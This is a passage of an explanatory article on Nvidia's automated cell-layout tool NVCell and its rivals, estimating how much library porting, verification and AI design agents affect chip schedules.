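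Solvers still need each rule as a formal condition, but BonnCell's developers have made these conditions easier to write. For each rule, one piece of code finds small groups of shapes that might break it, and another adds a condition to prevent this. For example, a condition might require the edges of two shapes to be at least a certain distance apart if both shapes are in the layout. The code follows the wording of the factories' rule manuals, which changes little between processes, so much of the code can be reused. Adapting BonnCell to a new industrial process now takes about as long as rewriting NVCell's checker by hand. NVCell's approach may still be simpler for awkward rules, but its advantage looks smaller than it did in 2021.

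Some programs combine the two approaches. *Routability Booster* (Song, Lin and Li, 2024) uses dynamic programming, which builds good placements out of smaller ones, and then a mixed-integer solver for the wiring. The solver can break spacing rules, at a penalty, as long as it connects every net. A maze router then tries to remove the violations, and if it fails, the program widens the cell with an idle gate or tries another placement. In NVCell, the maze router comes first. *Routability Booster* also keeps one M1 track free for wires from outside the cell, a concern missing from Nvidia's papers.

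### Has anyone tested NVCell against a rival?

No published study runs NVCell and a competing program on the same cells. Hougardy and colleagues cite NVCell's 2021 router among methods that may fail on some cells, and NVCell 2 among those that may give suboptimal results, but they tested neither. Cheng and colleagues include NVCell in a table of features and list its process as unspecified. *TOPCELL* comes closest to a direct comparison, since its experiments use both NVCell 2 and SO3-Cell, but on different cells and processes.

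These studies also leave out commercial layout generators. They use software from the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, only for tasks other than layout. Hougardy and colleagues check their cells with a Synopsys program, and Song and colleagues use Calibre, now a Siemens product. Cheng and colleagues use Cadence programs for LVS, parasitics and characterisation, and Synopsys programs to build their test block. The results therefore don't show whether a company could buy a layout program as good as NVCell or BonnCell.

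Outsiders can't run the missing test because NVCell and the library Nvidia used are both private. Nvidia could run it, because the code for CPCell is public and Hougardy and colleagues have released their 297 layouts for the invented 3nm process, including the netlists and the position of every transistor. Nvidia would have to write a rule checker for that process, but it could then compare NVCell's widths with widths that a solver has proved to be minimal.

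## How much faster does this make a new chip?

Nvidia ports its library once per process, and every chip it later makes in that process can use the same cells, so the time saved per chip is smaller than the time saved per port. The saving also depends on whether anyone was waiting for the library, because chip designers have plenty to do before they need it.

The best public estimate of a whole project's size comes from Nvidia's January 2026 presentation of Vera Rubin, a rack-sized computer with six new chips, at the CES trade show. A video at the event put the work at "15,000 engineer years since design began", according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). Dally's 80 person-months are about 6.7 person-years, or 1/2,250 of that total.

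That comparison understates the port's share of the work on a chip, because the 15,000 engineer-years presumably include circuit boards, cooling and cabling. If only a tenth of the work went into the chips, split equally among them, each chip would have taken 250 engineer-years, and a manual port used for only one chip would have added 2.7% to that. The true share is probably lower, since several chips can use one port.

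The estimate is rough. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all 40,000 of the company's engineers had worked on Vera Rubin, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA GTC Taipei 2026* (2026). Divided equally among them, 15,000 years of work is four and a half months each. Comparing costs gives a similar result. TweakTown's *NVIDIA spent $10 billion on developing its next-generation Blackwell GPU* reports Huang's estimate of the research budget for the previous generation. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), a manual port costs $3.3 million, or about 0.03% of that budget.

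### When does the library hold up a chip?

A step that takes little labor can still delay a project if other work has to wait for it. Engineers start a chip by deciding on its architecture. They then describe its behavior at the register-transfer level (RTL), in code that specifies how data moves between storage elements each clock cycle. They can simulate this code before any cells exist. They need the cell library when software turns the RTL into a netlist of cells, and again when they place and wire those cells.

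If the design rules are ready in month r, the port takes L months and the designers need the library in month s, then

waiting time = max(0, r + L − s)

Take an invented project that needs its library in month 18. A manual port takes ten months, while a port with NVCell takes two, to allow for updating the rule checker, characterising the cells and testing them:

| Design rules ready | Wait with a manual port | Wait with NVCell | Months saved |
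|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Month 18 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The labor saved is the same in every row, but the chip may arrive eight months earlier or no earlier. Designers can also shorten the wait by starting with a draft library or the foundry's own cells. A late change to the design rules would cause a much longer delay with a manual port than with NVCell. Dally did not say whether a library had ever delayed an Nvidia chip.

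### Trying out a process before it is fixed

Fast layout may be more valuable earlier, while a foundry is still deciding on the rules of a new process. In design-technology co-optimisation (DTCO), engineers try several cell architectures or draft rule sets, build test circuits with each and keep the best. Shaji (2026) writes in *Three Ways to Accelerate Cell Layout in DTCO* that DTCO requires many layouts and that foundries are investing heavily in new ways to develop their processes.

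*A Novel Framework for DTCO* shows the scale of such a search. It compares more than 400 cell architectures, with heights from 80 to 150nm, various spacings of gates and wires, and power rails either above the transistors or buried beneath them. Cells shorter than 120nm with four wiring tracks made blocks larger, because they were too hard to wire. A company would want to know this before committing to a short cell.

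A team of eight would need 333 years to produce 400 full libraries at ten months each. Test libraries can be much smaller, though, and Cheng and colleagues used only 40 cells for theirs. If NVCell lays out 3,000 cells in 12 hours, it would take about ten minutes to lay out 40 at the same average rate. One GPU could then lay out 400 such libraries in under three days.

The layouts are only part of each trial. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026), from Fudan University and the company PFTN Semiconductors, describes a program that varies the design rules and the manufacturing steps together. For each candidate, it simulates the manufacturing, characterises the cells, builds circuits from them and estimates yield, cost, power, speed and area. It then picks the next candidate using Bayesian optimisation, which NVCell 2 also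 uses for its weights.

The researchers compared the program's choices with two existing technologies under 1,001 weightings of their objectives, and the choices beat both in 73.9% of cases. They also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of designs offers better trade-offs. With a similar amount of computing, a search that mixed quick, rough evaluations with slow, accurate ones scored 94.3% higher than random search and 103.4% higher than the same kind of optimisation with only one level of accuracy. The one-level optimisation therefore did slightly worse than random search. The gain came from the quick evaluations, which suggests that a fast layout program would help such a search a great deal.

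Song and Park (2025), of Samsung, also describe a way to evaluate whole blocks before a design kit exists, and report using it to develop a process below 3nm. They found that results for single cells differed from results for blocks, partly because the two used different types of cell, so a larger library should narrow the gap.

There is less evidence for Nvidia. In their 2024 slides, Ho and colleagues list DTCO and exploring "more design space" among the benefits of automatic cell layout, and they laid out both four-track and five-track cells at 3nm. But Nvidia has published no case in which NVCell's results changed a process or determined a cell height. Its foundry, TSMC, sets the design rules, so Nvidia can only choose within them or ask for changes. Each draft of the rules also needs an updated rule checker, though changing a minimum spacing may mean editing only one number.

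### The "long pole" is verification

Dally said design verification is the slowest step between an executable model of the GPU and tape-out, when Nvidia sends the finished geometry to TSMC. PC Gamer quotes him calling it "the real long pole". Verification checks that a chip will do what its designers intended. LVS can confirm that a cell matches its netlist, but it can't detect a netlist that describes the wrong circuit.

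Engineers can't test every input, even for small parts. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers can instead prove mathematically that an adder is correct, which is called formal verification. A whole GPU also has memory, software and many units that work at once, so they combine proofs with simulations of selected cases.

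Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs (chips that users can rewire after manufacture). Verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Nvidia's verification share could be higher or lower than this industry-wide figure. Verification also overlaps with design, so other work can continue during that time.

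Many mistakes still get through. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others had to correct the design and send it back to the factory at least once. Harry Foster, who wrote the article, warns that the survey doesn't establish a cause. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the figures fit Dally's description.

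Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains why verification is harder to automate than cell layout. A product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct, every formal proof succeeds and the software starts up on an emulated chip. Engineers don't write down some of the assumptions behind those interactions until they test the finished chip. Until then, a program can't check for violations of those assumptions the way it counts design rule violations in a cell layout.

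AI is already common in this work, though mostly for separate tasks. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the same respondents use it beyond pilot projects, mainly for finding the causes of bugs, writing tests and measuring how much of a design the tests cover. Only 9.0% have integrated it broadly across verification. The main obstacles were integration with existing tools, data quality and engineers' trust in the results.

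### What other AI tools did Dally name?

PrefixRL designs adders by reinforcement learning. The slow part of adding two binary numbers is working out the carries, since each may depend on every lower bit. For each position, let g be 1 if both bits are 1, which produces a carry, and let p be 1 if exactly one bit is 1, which passes on a carry from below. Two neighbouring groups of positions combine as follows:

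g = g(high) OR (p(high) AND g(low))

p = p(high) AND p(low)

Any way of grouping neighbours gives the right carries, but the groupings differ in speed and size. Working through 64 positions one at a time takes 63 steps and 63 small combining circuits. A standard design that combines groups in parallel takes six steps but uses 192 circuits. PrefixRL searches the designs in between for one that is as small and low-power as possible and "barely meets timing", as Dally put it.

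Dally called the results "totally bizarre" and "20 or 30% better than the human designs". *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* gives the example of a 64-bit adder that takes up 25% less area than an equivalent designed by standard commercial tools rather than by people. As with narrower cells, the effect of such circuits on a chip depends on how much of its area they fill.

ChipNeMo is a language model that answers engineers' questions about Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia made it by further training two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on its internal documents and RTL code. Junior designers can ask it how a part of the GPU works instead of interrupting a senior colleague. It also summarises bug reports and sends them to the right designers, according to Computer Weekly. Dally described the time it saves senior designers as one of its biggest gains but gave no figure.

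Nvidia also explores possible designs with agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents run many experiments and narrow down the options early in a project, when engineers choose between architectures. A poor choice at that stage can reduce a chip's performance more than a slightly wide flip-flop can, so these agents may matter more than NVCell, but Dally gave no measurements for them.

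He said he would love to ask for a new GPU, go skiing for a couple of days and come back to find it finished, but that this is a long way off. When that becomes possible, he expects a master agent to direct specialised agents that negotiate with one another, much as engineers do in meetings.

### What did Nvidia add in July 2026?

Four months after Dally's talk, Nvidia announced more agents and faster computers for chip engineering. The press release (NVIDIA, 2026) says that Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's own language model, leads the open models on an RTL coding benchmark when paired with ACE-RTL, an agent from Nvidia's researchers. It also says that agents in a Siemens program have made library characterisation more than ten times faster. NVCell doesn't do this step. At Vangala's rate, characterising Nvidia's library takes 8 to 11 days, and a tenfold speedup would cut that to about one day.

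NVIDIA reported that its Vera processor ran selected workloads up to 1.5 times faster in two widely used verification programs, Cadence's Jasper for formal proofs and Synopsys's VCS for simulation. At 1.5 times the speed, a run takes a third less time. If such runs make up 60% of verification time (an invented share) and verification is half of the project, the whole project becomes 10% shorter. That could easily save more time than NVCell does, even though NVCell cuts its own task from ten months to one night.

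Cadence, which sells chip design software, promises much more. In June 2026, Cadence (2026) announced that its ChipStack agents would let Nvidia's engineers check RTL more than 40 times faster and cut a typical five-week verification loop to less than a day. Nvidia says it is the first customer to use ChipStack to verify its chips autonomously. Cadence was describing what engineers "will" do, and a project goes through many such loops, with people deciding in between what to test next. GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design* quotes a customer whose three-month trial on three design blocks cut verification time up to fourfold. That figure is more useful, but it is still a best case from a supplier's announcement.

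### What if the other steps speed up too?

NVCell had favourable conditions. A program can check each layout within seconds, the results are easy to compare by width, and no cell's layout depends on another's. Nvidia could therefore replace most of a large manual job, but a chip project contains so much other work that the overall effect is small. Speeding up one step of a project by a factor of k leaves

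new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / k

where f is the share of the schedule that the step used to take. Even if k is enormous, the project can't become shorter by more than f.

The case for a larger effect is that other steps may follow. Take an invented project of 36 months in which the steps follow one another, with half of the time going to verification and two months to waiting for the library:

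| What speeds up | Waiting for library | Design and layout | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 16 | 18 | 36 |
| The port | 0 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Verification as well, by a factor of 2 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Design and layout as well, by a factor of 2 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Speeding up the long steps modestly saves far more time than almost eliminating the short one. Nvidia says this is its aim. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) quotes Tim Costa, who runs the company's computational engineering business, as wanting to speed up "the full engineering loop, not isolated tools".

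There is some evidence that AI can handle more of that loop. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a startup's agent that turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor running at 1.48 gigahertz, roughly equal to a cheap Intel laptop chip of 2011. The agent's developers tested the design only in simulation and never manufactured it. A modern GPU is far larger, but the agent covered the steps from specification to layout, which NVCell was not meant to do.

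For AI hardware, tools that help engineers find better designs may also matter more than faster porting. Huang said at CES that the Rubin GPU has only 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor but five times the peak speed at low-precision arithmetic. A new process mainly helps raise the transistor count. Most of the remaining speedup came from design changes, including a four-bit number format.

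Verification is the main obstacle to this larger effect. The 18 months in the example could shrink a great deal if agents learn to find the unstated requirements that cause failures between blocks. If they mostly write tests for requirements engineers have already listed, people will still have to find the rest, some only after the first chips come back from the factory. None of these design tools shortens manufacturing time.

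Nvidia may also use the time it saves for more ambitious designs. Huang wants a new generation every year. He said the company's rule is to change no more than one or two chips in each, but it redesigned all six for Vera Rubin.
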